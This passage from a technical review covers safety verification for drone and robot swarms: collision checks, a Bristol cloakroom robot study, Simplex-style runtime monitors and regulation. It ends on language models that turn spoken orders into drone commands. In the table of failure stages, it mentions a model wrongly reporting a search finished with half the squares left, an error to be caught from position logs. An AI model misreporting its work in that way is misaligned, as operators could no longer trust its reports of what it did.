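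Tran and colleagues included transfer time in their version of the formula and calculated a maximum of 64 to 168 drones, but their simulated messages took only 1 to 2.6 milliseconds each. With the 0.3 seconds measured outdoors, the same formula would give a maximum of fewer than three drones, although eight flew. The formula assumes that each drone handles the transfer of one message at a time, while in practice several messages can be waiting or travelling at once. A useful estimate would need a model of the shared channel, which neither version has.

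For very large swarms, Phillips and colleagues recommend giving each drone its own time slot for transmitting. This would prevent messages from colliding, but the number of slots would limit the swarm's size. Drones could also transmit less. In a related project that the US National Science Foundation lists under one of the same grants, seven outdoor drones varied how often they communicated according to how well the swarm was doing. They used fewer resources, and their onboard collision check worked better.

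### What a clear check guarantees

Tran and colleagues proved that their method is sound, meaning that if it finds no possible collision, none will happen before the boxes expire. The proof requires each box to contain everything the drone might do, but the boxes in the outdoor flights did not.

The motion model extrapolates the drone's present motion from its measured velocity and acceleration. In the notation above, the set of commands U contains only the command to continue as now, and the set of disturbances D is empty except for what the velocity error covers. In the rendezvous test, slow drones had small, separate boxes just before the order, and every check classified them as safe for the next four seconds. The order immediately invalidated those results, because the model had assumed that the drones would continue their present motion. The next check, at most half a second later,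 and the messages that followed it protected the drones.

The original method has a similar gap. Tran and colleagues use a more detailed quadcopter model, but they hold its command fixed for two seconds, even though the controller can change the command every 0.2 seconds.

A four-second box that allowed for every command would be 75 metres wide for a hovering drone that could accelerate at 5 m/s² in any direction, up to its top speed. Two such boxes would hardly fit into the test area. A one-second box would be only 11 metres wide, but it would often be nearly out of date by the time the message arrived.

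The measurement bounds are also open to question. The 1.5-metre error bound is smaller than the 2 to 3 metres that Vásárhelyi and colleagues reported for their outdoor flock, although newer receivers may do better. Clock error matters less because the drones compare whole boxes instead of positions at matching moments, so a few milliseconds make almost no difference. The 2019 method subtracts the possible clock error from the period in which a box is valid, while the outdoor version assumes that satellite time has synchronised the drones perfectly.

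The method's largest gap is its handling of lost messages. A drone that has received nothing from a neighbour cannot check whether it is safe, but the method as described has it fly on. It could instead stop whenever its latest box from any neighbour expired, which with typical delays would happen after seven lost messages in a row. Eight drones have 56 one-way links, so even if losses were independent, there would be six or seven stops a minute across the swarm, which would make it almost useless with this radio.

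In the flights by Phillips and colleagues, an alarm with generous margins worked every time they tried it. That supports a more modest claim than their conclusion that this is "a sound method for assured swarm safety". The alarm worked largely because the four-second horizon left room for a slow radio, several lost messages and an imprecise model.

A different reachable set could make the proof match the flight more closely. *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, by Llanes, Abate and Coogan, computes the set for a backup controller instead of the current motion, and applies this to two drones. If the backup is to brake and hover, the check is whether the drone could still stop safely, and the box covers a manoeuvre that the drone will carry out when something goes wrong. Braking from 10 m/s at 5 m/s² takes two seconds and 10 metres, so the boxes could also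 be much smaller. Each drone would still have to learn in time what space its neighbours need.

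## Comparing model, simulation and robots in a cloakroom swarm

The proof behind the eight-drone check covered simpler motion than the drones flew, so the flights couldn't confirm it directly. A team led from the University of Bristol tried to close this kind of gap by checking the same requirement on a formal model, in two simulators and on real robots. The robots are wheeled machines, 25 centimetres across, that fetch coats and bags in a public cloakroom. Each decides locally where to go.

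The way of writing requirements and the method of comparison carry over to drones, but the numerical results don't. A wheeled robot can stop when it detects a problem, whereas a quadcopter has to keep its motors running to stay in the air. Drones may also have to fly in wind, which is absent in a cloakroom.

Each robot described in *DOTS* (Jones, Milner and colleagues, 2022) weighs 3 kilograms and carries five cameras and 16 laser distance sensors. Bags sit on trays with legs, and a robot drives under a tray and lifts it. New control software must pass a safety check in simulation before it can run on the real robots, but Jones and colleagues concede that "even defining safety for a swarm is an open question".

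### Requirements on the group and on one robot

In *AERoS*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) propose a six-stage process for answering that question. They adapted it from guidance on machine learning, with emergence instead of learning as the source of unpredictability.

| Stage | Takes in | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Hazards, and descriptions of the site, the robots and the intended group behaviour | Safety requirements for the swarm |
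| Requirements | Those safety requirements | Measurable versions with thresholds, reviewed and tried in simulation |
| Data | The measurable requirements | Test environments, and the measures for judging results |
| Design | Requirements and test environments | Local rules, with the reasons for choosing them |
| Verification | Local rules, requirements and test scenarios | A log of which requirements the swarm meets |
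| Deployment | The verified rules and the site description | Working robots, a list of expected differences from the tests, and results of realistic trials |

Each stage also produces a written argument that links its evidence to a safety claim, and the six arguments together form the safety case. A problem at any stage can send the engineers back to an earlier one.

In the requirements, "the swarm shall" introduces a limit on the group, and "the swarm agents shall" usually introduces a limit on each robot.

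| Applies to | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The group | Fewer than one collision above 0.5 m/s in a day of operation without faults |
| The group | Fewer than 10% of robots stationary outside the delivery area at any time, where "stationary" means not having moved for more than 10 seconds |
| Each robot | Speed below 0.25 m/s within 3 metres of a member of the public |

An engineer can check the speed limit with one robot and one person. Checking the limit on stationary robots requires the whole swarm, because robots that each have a good reason to wait can together block a route. Designers can choose which local rule to use to meet the limit on stationary robots.

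A percentage limit on stopped robots has odd effects as the swarm changes size. It allows none to stop in a swarm of five, where one robot is 20%, but allows 99 to stop in a swarm of 1,000, even if they all stand in the same doorway. A limit on the share of drones hovering would have the same problem.

Some thresholds are also too fine to test. One allows less than a 0.1% increase in high-speed collisions when half the robots have motor faults. If the normal rate is below one collision a day, that permits less than one extra collision in 1,000 days.

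A safety engineer reviewed the requirements, and the team tested all but one of them in simulation. The remaining requirement is that everyone in the cloakroom must carry a device that sends their location to the robots. The speed limits near people may well depend on this device. Abeywickrama and colleagues say that AERoS suits airborne swarms too, but in 2023 a worked example of the whole process was still future work.

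### Counting robots instead of tracking them

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) took requirements from AERoS and checked them with several methods in *A Multi-Level Corroborative Approach for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Robotic Swarms*. The idea of using such methods to check one another comes from *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2019). The swarm study also appeared in 2025 conference proceedings as *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*.

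Five robots had 200 seconds to find three trays in a room 3.7 metres square and bring them to a delivery area along the right-hand wall. A fire exit in the opposite corner had a red zone of 85 by 185 centimetres in front of it. No robot was ever to enter the red zone, and no more than one at a time was to enter the 50-centimetre-wide amber strip around it.

The formal model has six states: searching, picking up, dropping off, and a separate collision-avoidance state for each of these. Because it records only how many robots are in each state, not which ones, five robots have 252 joint states instead of 7,776.

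Probabilities govern the moves between states. At each time step, a searching robot starts to avoid an obstacle with probability Pₐ. If it doesn't, it finds a tray with probability Pₛ. Of 100 searching robots, the expected numbers are therefore

100Pₐ avoiding, 100(1 − Pₐ)Pₛ picking up, and 100(1 − Pₐ)(1 − Pₛ) still searching.

If Pₐ is 0.2 and Pₛ is 0.1, the counts are 20, 8 and 72. Similar equations cover the other states. Counts alone don't show where the robots are, so the fire-exit requirement needs an extra label that records whether a robot is in each zone.

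The team checked its models with PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities as well as giving true-or-false verdicts. A typical query is

P=? [F<=T "unsafe_amber_critical"],

which asks for the probability that at least two robots are in the amber zone at some moment within time T. The team wrote about 55 such properties.

| Method | Runs of 200 seconds | Requirements checked |
|---|---|---|
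| Simple simulator | 1,000 | Fire exit, stationary robots |
| Detailed simulator | 10 | Fire exit |
| Real robots | 5 | Fire exit |

The PRISM models used data from both simulators. The simple simulator treats trays as circles and assumes that robots always recognise objects correctly. The detailed one includes friction, collisions and sensor noise, and runs the same control code as the real robots.

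The swarm breaks the fire-exit requirement under every method. In the model based on the simple simulator, a robot is in the red zone 11 seconds after the start. The swarm also breaks the limit on stationary robots in that model, although in a swarm of five, a single robot can break it by stopping for long enough. The modelled robots spend more time avoiding each other and the walls than working, which could lead to livelock. The team plans to add random time limits to the avoidance states.

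### A model that repeats its source

Researchers usually give a counting model a few measured probabilities, such as Pₐ and Pₛ, and use the model checker to compute their consequences, perhaps for swarm sizes that nobody has simulated. The Bristol team put much more of the simulation data into its model. It averaged the runs, took one sample per second, sorted the share of robots in each state into five bands, and labelled the seconds in which a robot was in a forbidden zone.

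The result seems close to a timeline with 200 entries. In the model based on the detailed simulator, PRISM counted 46 states with a robot in the red zone and reported an average of 0.23, which is 46 out of 200. The simulator's average time in the red zone was 46 seconds. PRISM was returning a number the team had put in, so its agreement with the simulator here is not extra evidence.

A more conventional model would still inherit the simulator's errors. If real robots need 15 seconds to get under a tray and simulated ones need 5, a model fitted to the simulation will have a pick-up probability about three times too high. PRISM can then search every run of that model, but its answers will be exact only for the model, not for the real swarm. They will also match the simulation closely, so only the trials on real robots can expose the error.

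Building the model helped the verification engineers find an error in the simple simulator. The simulator had no drop-off state, so robots went straight from picking up a tray to searching for another. The designers corrected this.

The same dependence appears in work on drones. In *The Effect of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime on Performance*, Abioye, Hunt and colleagues (2024) ran a PRISM model during a delivery mission to predict when a swarm of 4 to 10 drones would finish. Sixty volunteers added or removed drones to deliver 40 parcels within six minutes. With the prediction on screen, they delivered an average of 39.6 parcels in 314 seconds, compared with 38.8 parcels in 329 seconds without it. The drones were simulated, so the experiment shows that operators can use such a prediction, but not that it would be accurate for real aircraft.

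One solution is to fit the model to real machines, as *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025) did by calibrating its simulated drones on recorded flights. Some flights should be left out of the fitting and used to test the result.

### Where the robots and the simulators disagreed

The methods led to the same conclusion but gave different figures. The table gives the average time out of 200 seconds. Its last column is calculated from the zone sizes, assuming five robots that ignore the exit and spread evenly over the floor.

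| Situation | Simple simulator | Detailed simulator | Real robots | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 14 s | 46 s | 73 s | 91 s |
| One robot in the amber zone | Not reported | 31 s | 80 s | 81 s |
| More than one in the amber zone | Not reported | 11 s | 44 s | 66 s |

Despite its 1,000 runs, the simple simulator was further from the real robots than the detailed one with 10.

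The real robots came fairly close to an even spread because the zones were only tape on the floor, and the robots did not respond to them. The team proposes putting a radio beacon at the exit and programming the robots to avoid it. Without that change, robots that wander at random will almost certainly enter a zone that covers 11% of the room. One of the trays probably made the problem worse. If the published coordinates are measured from the centre of the room, as the testbed's own coordinates are, that tray stood exactly at a corner of the red zone.

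The tray may also explain part of the gap between the simulators and the robots. A real robot has to line itself up by camera to get under a tray, and any extra time it needed at that corner would count as time in a zone. The tracking cameras could also lose sight of a robot under a tray, once for 22.8 seconds, and the team filled such gaps with the nearest recorded position. Someone could check both effects in the public raw data.

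Chance could also explain the difference between simulation and reality, but the study gives only averages, without the spread needed to check this. When Jones and colleagues ran a similar task five times with the same type of robot, it took between 99 and 327 seconds. The average of those five runs has a standard error of about 42 seconds. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest that the difference might shrink over many runs, but more runs would reduce only the part that is due to chance.

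The detailed simulator's figures are also inconsistent with the study's counting rule. The study counts a robot in the red zone as being in the amber zone too, so the time with at least one robot in the amber zone should be no shorter than the time with at least one in the red. But the simulator's amber times add up to 42 seconds, and its red time is 46. Either its figures were counted by a different rule, or the 46 counts two robots in the red zone for one second as two seconds. The fourfold difference in the last row is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

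### How much the agreement is worth

One real robot in the red zone is enough to refute "no robot ever enters the red zone", so the physical trials disprove it without the other methods. The agreement between the methods gives some reason to look for violations in simulation first, where they take little effort to find. But this case was easy, because the robots had no rule about the exit. A simulator can predict this case correctly and still miss a rare failure in a swarm that does have such a rule.

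Showing that the model, simulations and robots agree that a swarm is safe would take much more evidence. Suppose the team adds the beacon and sees no violation in five physical runs. At 95% confidence, up to 45% of runs could still contain one. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 runs without a violation. The simulations could make up for some of the missing runs, but only if their errors were small or known to overstate the risk of a violation. The detailed simulator also shares its control code with the robots, so a mistake in that code would affect both.

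### Measuring the gap

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two quantities that people often confuse. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated world and the real one. To measure the part due to motion, one takes situations that real robots get into, compares the simulator's prediction of what happens next with what really happens, and averages the error. Another part concerns what the sensors report. The performance gap is the difference in results for the same control program:

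G = |J(simulation) − J(reality)|,

where J is the average score. If J is the time in the red zone, G is 27 seconds for the detailed simulator and 59 for the simple one.

The sign of the error, which this formula removes, is essential for a safety bound. Overstating the time in a forbidden zone leads to needless caution, but understating it, as both simulators did here, can make an unsafe swarm look acceptable.

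A small performance gap doesn't prove that a simulator is accurate either, because errors can cancel. In *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026), real ground robots had a protective software layer that the simulator lacked. This software made them slow down and turn away from each other earlier, so they did better on one task than the simulated robots did.

Finding the cause of a mismatch between simulated and real flights can make a simulator much more accurate, as measurements on a single drone show. *Task-Driven Closed-Loop Design Optimization of Passively Morphing Quadrotors* (2026) compared 50 simulated and 50 real flights through a narrow gap. The simulator underestimated the typical peak rotation speed by 15% and the peak tilt by 42%. The real drone was 20% heavier than the simulated one, and its motors responded about 14 milliseconds late. Adding the measured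 weight and motor response to the simulator reduced the errors to 6% and 4%. The tilt remained a fair test of the simulator because the corrections came from the drone's parts, not from its tilt in the gap.

In a swarm, the size of the gap can depend on how often the program runs. Imran, Abdalwhab and colleagues (2026), in *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics*, ran the same code on tabletop robots, large wheeled robots and small drones. In one routine, the robots move out from the centre of the group and back again. A cycle took 7.6 seconds on the large robots, 12 on the tabletop robots and 27 on the drones. The program counted steps instead of seconds, and the large robots ran 21 steps a second while the drones ran about 6. All three swarms performed a recognisable version of the routine, but the drones would have failed a requirement to return within 20 seconds, which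 both kinds of ground robot would have met. The drones would also need wider lanes, because they flew in loops while the ground robots went out and back along nearly the same line.

Some engineers accept that simulation and reality will differ, and try to make the simulation the harder of the two. *Simulate Less, Expect More* (2023) proposes making simulated robots deliberately less capable than real ones, so that a behaviour that works in simulation should also work in reality. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors* (2025) applied this to eight real robots after measuring their capabilities. The Budapest team had a similar aim when it exaggerated the errors in its flocking simulator.

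Assuming that robots are less capable than they are works well for checking that they get a task done, but it isn't always the safer assumption. Slower robots in the cloakroom simulator would take longer to deliver their trays, which is suitably pessimistic. But they would also take longer to reach the fire exit, which would make the swarm look safer than it is.

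## A trusted monitor that can override the swarm software

Both cloakroom simulators understated the time robots spent in the forbidden zone, so a swarm can pass its tests and still misbehave when deployed. Runtime assurance prepares for this with a simple, verified monitor that checks the complex, unverified software in flight and can switch control to a backup. The complex software can be a neural network or a flocking algorithm that nobody fully understands, because the safety argument rests on the monitor and the backup.

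The idea comes from the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed for single machines at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It has three parts:

- The advanced controller performs the task well, but nobody has proved it safe.
- The baseline controller is a verified backup that only has to keep the machine safe.
- The decision module chooses which of the two is in control.

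Unlike a safety filter, which only adjusts commands, Simplex hands the whole aircraft over to the backup.

### Switching while the backup can still recover

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes admissible states from recoverable ones. A state is admissible if it breaks no bound, and recoverable if the backup can keep the system within its bounds from then on. A drone 5 metres from a wall is in an admissible state, but if it is flying at the wall at 10 m/s and needs 10 metres to stop, the state isn't recoverable. The decision module therefore has to switch to the backup while the state is still recoverable, which can be long before the drone breaks a bound.

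To measure how close two drones are to that point, Mehmood and colleagues use the barrier function h from the safety filters (the permitted closing speed minus the actual one). The decision module runs every η seconds. Let λ be η times the fastest rate at which h could fall at that moment, with both drones choosing the worst possible commands. The rules are:

- switch to the backup if h < λ
- switch back if h > mλ, where m is greater than 1.

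The gap between the two thresholds stops the drone from flicking between controllers.

Suppose two drones are 3 metres apart and flying head-on, must stay 2 metres apart, and can each accelerate or brake at 5 m/s². They could stop in time from a closing speed of up to 4.5 m/s. With η at 0.1 seconds and m at 2, the rules give:

| Closing speed | h | λ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 2.97 m/s | 1.34 m/s | The backup hands control back |
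| 2.5 m/s | 1.97 m/s | 1.56 m/s | No change |
| 3 m/s | 1.47 m/s | 1.67 m/s | The backup takes over |

This check is slightly too lenient, because h falls faster as the drones get closer and λ uses only the rate at the start of the step. At a closing speed of 2.8 m/s, the check leaves the advanced controllers in charge. If both drones then accelerate fully towards each other for 0.1 seconds, they need 72 centimetres to stop but have only 67. In the journal version, also called *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, Mehmood, Roy and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that bounding this kind of error would make the check more rigorous, but they leave that for later.

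### When the neighbours have to brake too

A drone approaching a wall depends only on its own braking, but a drone approaching another drone also depends on what the other one does. Two drones that approach each other at 4.4 m/s from 3 metres apart can keep their 2-metre separation only if both brake. If one brakes while the other's software keeps it flying at a steady speed, the gap shrinks by nearly 2 metres before they stop closing, and they have only 1 metre to spare. A drone's backup therefore depends on its neighbours' behaviour, and those neighbours may still be running unverified software.

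In the distributed version, every drone has its own advanced controller, backup and decision module, and switches independently. Mehmood and colleagues account for each drone's dependence on its neighbours in two ways. Each decision module assumes that the neighbours will choose their most dangerous commands during the next step. When two drones are both on backup, each takes half of the pair's braking limit, as in Wang and colleagues' filter. The halves add up to the full limit only if both drones apply them at the same moment, so the proof requires all drones to update simultaneously.

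The proof also requires the backup to have at least one permitted command. The 2020 theorem didn't state this condition, but the 2022 version does. The condition can fail when neighbours squeeze a drone, as they did in the corridor example.

#### The flocking simulations

Mehmood and colleagues used Reynolds's three rules as the advanced controller, with weights chosen so that the flock would be safe once it had settled, but before then the rules alone let drones come too close. With the monitors added, 15 drones kept their distance in all 100 simulated runs of 50 seconds, and the backups were in control only 3.44% of the time. The backup could not have flown the mission alone, because when it was in control throughout, the drones moved safely out of one another's range and the flock dispersed.

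In a harder test, with thirty drones in the same starting area, the original switching rule allowed collisions in 27 of 100 runs. The researchers attribute all of these collisions to drones with no permitted command. They then added a second trigger, which switches to the backup when the limits are close to ruling out every command. The decision module calculates how much all the limits could tighten at once and still leave a permitted command, and it switches if this reserve falls below a threshold.

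| Switching rule | Runs with a collision | Time on backup |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 27 of 100 | 4.79% |
| Reserve of at least 15 | 1 of 100 | 6.80% |
| Reserve of at least 30 | 0 of 100 | 9.38% |

Removing the collisions is worth the extra time on backup. But the second trigger has not been proven to work, and seeing no collisions in 100 runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with collisions in up to 3% of runs.

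The squeezed states were also extremely rare. The paper reports that they made up 0.0196% of the states on backup, but that would be only about 14 states across all 100 runs, too few to explain collisions in 27 of them. The figure is probably a share of all states, which would mean about 290 squeezed states. Either way, a test that sampled states at random would hardly ever have found one.

A drone must also detect its neighbours from far enough away to brake in time. In *Collision-Free 3D Flocking Using the Distributed Simplex Architecture*, Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2021) simulated eight drones that flew past three box-shaped obstacles without a collision, spending 7.8% of the time under backup control. Their formula required a sensing range of at least 2.8 metres, and they used 4. However, the formula accounted for the speed of only one drone in each pair. Two drones approaching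 each other at the top speed of 2.5 m/s can together cover 1 metre between checks and another 1.25 metres while braking, so keeping them 2 metres apart requires a range of 4.25 metres. The 2022 paper corrects the formula. The 2021 flight was safe because no two drones met head-on at full speed at the edge of their sensing range, a case the proof was supposed to cover.

All of these tests were simulations with exact knowledge of the neighbours' positions and velocities. The simulated monitor also could not crash, overheat or lose power.

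### A monitor on its own hardware

A monitor that runs on the same computer as the swarm software can fail with it. In *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*, Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues (2026) propose putting the monitor on separate hardware with its own wiring to the flight computers. "Fail-operational" means the system continues its task after a fault instead of only stopping safely. Their example is a search-and-rescue swarm flying beyond the pilot's sight over a thinly populated area.

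The approach starts from the hazard analysis that engineers use for crewed aircraft, which lists what could go wrong, grades its severity and sets a maximum rate for each grade. An uncontrolled crash of one drone is "hazardous" and must happen less than once in ten million flight hours (10⁻⁷ per hour). A collision between drones is "catastrophic", with a limit of once in a billion hours (10⁻⁹). Failing to find the missing person is "minor", with a limit of once in a thousand hours, because the grades reflect danger from the aircraft, not the value of the mission.

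The severity then determines the design assurance level, which sets how rigorously engineers must develop and check each part. Level A is the strictest, and Level E has no requirements.

- The safety monitor is at level B.
- The flight computers, which keep the drone stable and navigate, are at level C. There are two of them, and Giacomossi and colleagues argue that this redundancy makes up for the lower level.
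- The mission computer is at level D. It runs the swarm coordination, object detection and collision avoidance.

The main advantage of separating the monitor from the swarm software is that engineers can replace the swarm algorithm without repeating the most demanding checks, as long as the monitor can keep the swarm within its limits whatever the new algorithm does.

#### Three contracts

The monitor enforces three contracts. Each one states what the monitor assumes, for example that it has power and working sensors, and what it guarantees when those assumptions hold.

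| Contract | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Propulsion | A motor's speed differs too much from its command, or the battery voltage is too low | Limit the drone's speed |
| Navigation | The satellites are badly placed for an accurate position | Land |
| Communication | The radio signal is too weak, or no message has arrived for too long | Return to base |

The monitor also summarises the drone's condition in a "health vector", which grades propulsion, navigation and communication as nominal, degraded or failed. The drone broadcasts this vector, and the swarm software uses it to reassign tasks. Drones bid for each task, and the lowest bid wins. A bid is the drone's distance to the task plus a penalty for poor health. For a damaged drone, the penalty is infinite for tasks that need agility, so it never wins them, but finite for hovering as a radio relay, so it can still do that.

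Giacomossi and colleagues trace one fault through the design. A short circuit reduces the thrust of one of a drone's six motors by 40%. The monitor detects this within 50 milliseconds, and within another 50 it commands the flight computer to fly on four motors and limits the drone's speed. After half a second, neighbouring drones have taken over the damaged drone's search area, and the damaged drone becomes a relay.

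The 100 milliseconds come from an estimate of how long a drone takes to tip by 30 degrees, beyond which it may not recover. The paper quotes 80 to 150 milliseconds for its 10-kilogram example drone, but its formula gives 93. After 100 milliseconds, the drone would have tipped by 34 degrees. The estimate assumes a much larger loss of thrust than the fault in the example would cause, so the design may well be fast enough, but these figures don't show it.

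### One crash in ten million hours

The target of 10⁻⁷ per hour is equivalent to one crash in about 1,100 years of continuous flight. Giacomossi and colleagues calculate that to meet it, the monitor must catch and contain more than 9,991 of every 10,000 dangerous faults, a coverage above 0.9991.

A simple division shows how reliable the rest of the drone must be. If the monitor misses 0.0009 of the faults and the total must stay below 10⁻⁷, then dangerous faults may occur at a rate of up to

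10⁻⁷ / 0.0009 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour,

or once in about 9,000 hours. The monitor therefore has to make the drone roughly a thousand times safer than it would be alone.

The paper reaches nearly the same figure with a Markov model, in which a drone moves between three states (normal, safely degraded and crashed) at fixed rates. The model sets the flight computer's failure rate at 10⁻⁴ per hour and adds 10⁻⁸ for failures of the monitor itself:

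10⁻⁴ × 0.0009 + 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁷.

The only difference from the simple division is the allowance for the monitor. Giacomossi and colleagues leave out a second failure in an already degraded drone, the one step that would have made the Markov model more informative. They put the chance of this during a ten-minute return at 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ and call it "below the Hazardous threshold", although it is 170 times the threshold of 10⁻⁷. Their conclusion still holds, because that chance applies only after a first fault, and multiplying it by the rate of first faults gives a negligible 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. But in their example the damaged drone stays in the air as a relay. If it does so for an hour, the combined rate rises to 10⁻⁸ per hour and the required coverage rises to 0.9992.

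#### What the figure leaves out

The model uses the failure rate of a flight computer. Motors, batteries and propellers also fail, and the paper's worked example begins with a motor failure. If all dangerous faults together occur once in 1,000 hours instead of once in 10,000, the monitor needs a coverage of 0.99991, which requires level A according to the paper.

The model also assumes that the monitor and the computers it watches fail independently. Giacomossi and colleagues acknowledge that a shared power supply or clock could break this assumption. If just one flight-computer failure in a thousand also disables the monitor, those failures alone use up the entire 10⁻⁷ allowance. The calculation for the two flight computers also assumes independence when it multiplies 10⁻⁴ by 10⁻⁴ to get 10⁻⁸. If both run the same software, a bug can stop both at once. If only 1% of failures affect both,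 the rate of losing both is 10⁻⁶.

The target applies to one drone's flight hours. A swarm of ten accumulates ten flight hours every hour, so if each drone only just met the target, the swarm would have about one crash per million hours of operation.

Nobody has measured the monitor's coverage, which is the share of faults it catches. An assurance level describes only how carefully engineers developed the monitor. To support a coverage of 0.9991 at 95% confidence, engineers would have to inject about 3,300 representative faults without the monitor missing one. That is feasible in a laboratory and far easier than demonstrating the crash rate directly, which would take 30 million flight hours without a crash. Giacomossi and colleagues plan hardware tests, but so far the evidence consists of the model, the worked example and a table that links each hazard to a countermeasure.

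### Hazards that no contract covers

None of the three contracts mentions the distance between drones. Giacomossi and colleagues say that the monitor validates every trajectory from the swarm software, which is why they allow that software to be at level D. But the contracts cover motors, battery, satellites and radio, and a drone can pass all these checks while flying straight at a healthy neighbour.

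That leaves the swarm planner and the onboard collision avoidance. In the paper's fault tree, two drones collide only if both fail, but they run on the same mission computer, so one failure can disable both. The monitor would detect that the computer had gone silent and could order a return to base, but the drone would fly home without collision avoidance. Giacomossi and colleagues give each drone its own altitude for a mass return, which is a better plan than the Docklands operator had. The drones would still have to climb or descend past one another to reach those altitudes.

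The collision calculation also uses the wrong limit. The paper multiplies the swarm software's failure rate by 0.0009, the fraction of failures the monitor misses, and compares the result with 10⁻⁷, but its own hazard table sets the limit for collisions at 10⁻⁹. Even if the monitor did check trajectories, meeting that limit would require the swarm software to send out a dangerous one no more than once in about 900,000 hours. That is a demanding requirement for software that was given a monitor because it is unpredictable.

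The navigation contract has a narrower gap. It measures how well the satellites are spread across the sky, so it can't detect a false signal or a bad position estimate like the one that took the Durham drone out of its geofence.

Giacomossi and colleagues describe runtime assurance for groups of drones as unexplored, which overlooks Mehmood and colleagues' work. The two designs would complement each other well. Mehmood and colleagues keep healthy drones apart but assume that nothing breaks, while Giacomossi and colleagues respond to broken parts but leave separation to untrusted software. An obvious next step is to add the pairwise switching rule to the isolated monitor as a fourth contract. The monitor would then need a trusted source for the positions of neighbouring drones, but in the present design those positions arrive by radio through the mission system.

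#### A simpler monitor that has flown

*SwarmNxt* (Toumieh, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more modest monitor that has flown on real drones. The program lands a drone if the drone leaves a set zone or its position estimate becomes too uncertain. Six drones flew for about two hours in total without a collision, in an indoor arena where cameras supplied their positions.

The flights are little test of the monitor, since the planning software kept the drones apart. They did reveal a problem that a paper design can't: the program that steers each drone had 10 milliseconds for each update and once took 40. This caused no harm, because the flight controller held the last command and the planner allowed 45 centimetres for steering errors that never exceeded 30. Two hours without a collision is compatible with a rate of up to 1.5 collisions an hour, about 15 million times the crash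 rate that Giacomossi and colleagues aim for. Their separate monitor and duplicate computers would also be too heavy for these 660-gram drones. They intend the design for aircraft above 10 kilograms, which excludes most light-show drones as well.

### What regulators ask for

ASTM F3269, a technical standard from ASTM International, sets out how to bound the behaviour of a drone's complex software with a runtime monitor. It is not a law, and as Giacomossi and colleagues point out, it deals with one aircraft at a time. So an operator can follow it for every drone and still have no argument about how the drones behave together.

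An international group of aviation authorities developed the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which grades a planned operation from I to VI by its risk to people on the ground and to other aircraft. The grade determines how much evidence the operator must provide. The search-and-rescue example is at grade IV. Giacomossi and colleagues chose the limit of 10⁻⁷ from civil aviation because SORA calls for recognised airworthiness standards at that grade. In the European Union, a swarm under one pilot normally needs an authorisation from a national aviation authority, and the risk assessment for that authorisation usually follows SORA.

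Under section 107.35 of the United States federal aviation rules, nobody may pilot or act as visual observer for more than one drone at the same time (reproduced in Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.35 Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft*). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive the rule, and its *Part 107 Waivers* directs applicants to guidance on explaining how they will fly safely. One waiver the FAA (2025) granted lets a single pilot fly several small drones. The FAA can cancel it at any time, and breaking any of its conditions counts as a violation.

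A new set of rules, Part 108, would cover routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. The FAA published its proposal in August 2025 and had until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the White House's regulatory office had been reviewing it since July. The proposal would move responsibility from the individual pilot to the operating company, which would need a supervisor for overall safety and coordinators for individual flights, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. It sets no general limit on how many drones one person may oversee. FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* explains that the FAA would decide that case by case. Each company would therefore have to argue that one person and the onboard software can keep the whole group within its bounds.

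## Drones that take orders through a language model

One person can direct several drones more easily if the drones accept orders in ordinary sentences. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can turn a sentence into commands for the aircraft, but this adds a new source of error. The filters and monitors described so far enforce bounds that an engineer wrote down in numbers. A language model has to work out the task, and often the bounds, from a sentence, and no formal specification defines the correct interpretation. A proof that a flight satisfies a formula does not show that the formula matches what the operator meant.

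Suppose an operator tells four drones to "search the field but keep away from the road". The field is 200 metres long and 100 metres wide, and the road runs along one of its long sides. A reasonable translation into temporal logic divides the field into n squares and requires

□ (r ≥ 30 m) ∧ ◇ searched₁ ∧ ◇ searched₂ ∧ … ∧ ◇ searchedₙ,

where r is the distance from the road to the nearest drone, and searchedₖ means that some drone has photographed square k from above.

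Much of this is guesswork. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) separates doubt about which object or place an order refers to from doubt about how to carry it out. "The field" and "the road" can cause the first kind, and "search" and "keep away" the second. The operator never mentioned 30 metres and may only have wanted to stop the drones flying over traffic. The formula also can't be satisfied, because 30% of the field lies within 30 metres of the road.

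The order passes through five stages, and each needs a different check.

| Stage | Possible error | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | The model picks the wrong field or road | The operator, if the system marks both on a map before take-off |
| Formula | The ban covers the search but not the flight home | The operator, if the system shows the paths that each reading allows |
| Plan | Entering the field once counts as searching it | A count of the squares photographed in a simulated flight |
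| Command check | A waypoint lies over the road | A geofence, if somebody has drawn the road into it |
| Flight | The model reports that the search is finished when half the squares remain | The drones' position logs |

### How accurately models translate orders

Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, study the order "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A". It has two grammatical readings:

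◇≤10 B ∨ (◇≤10 C ∧ □≤10 ¬A)

◇≤10 (B ∨ C) ∧ □≤10 ¬A.

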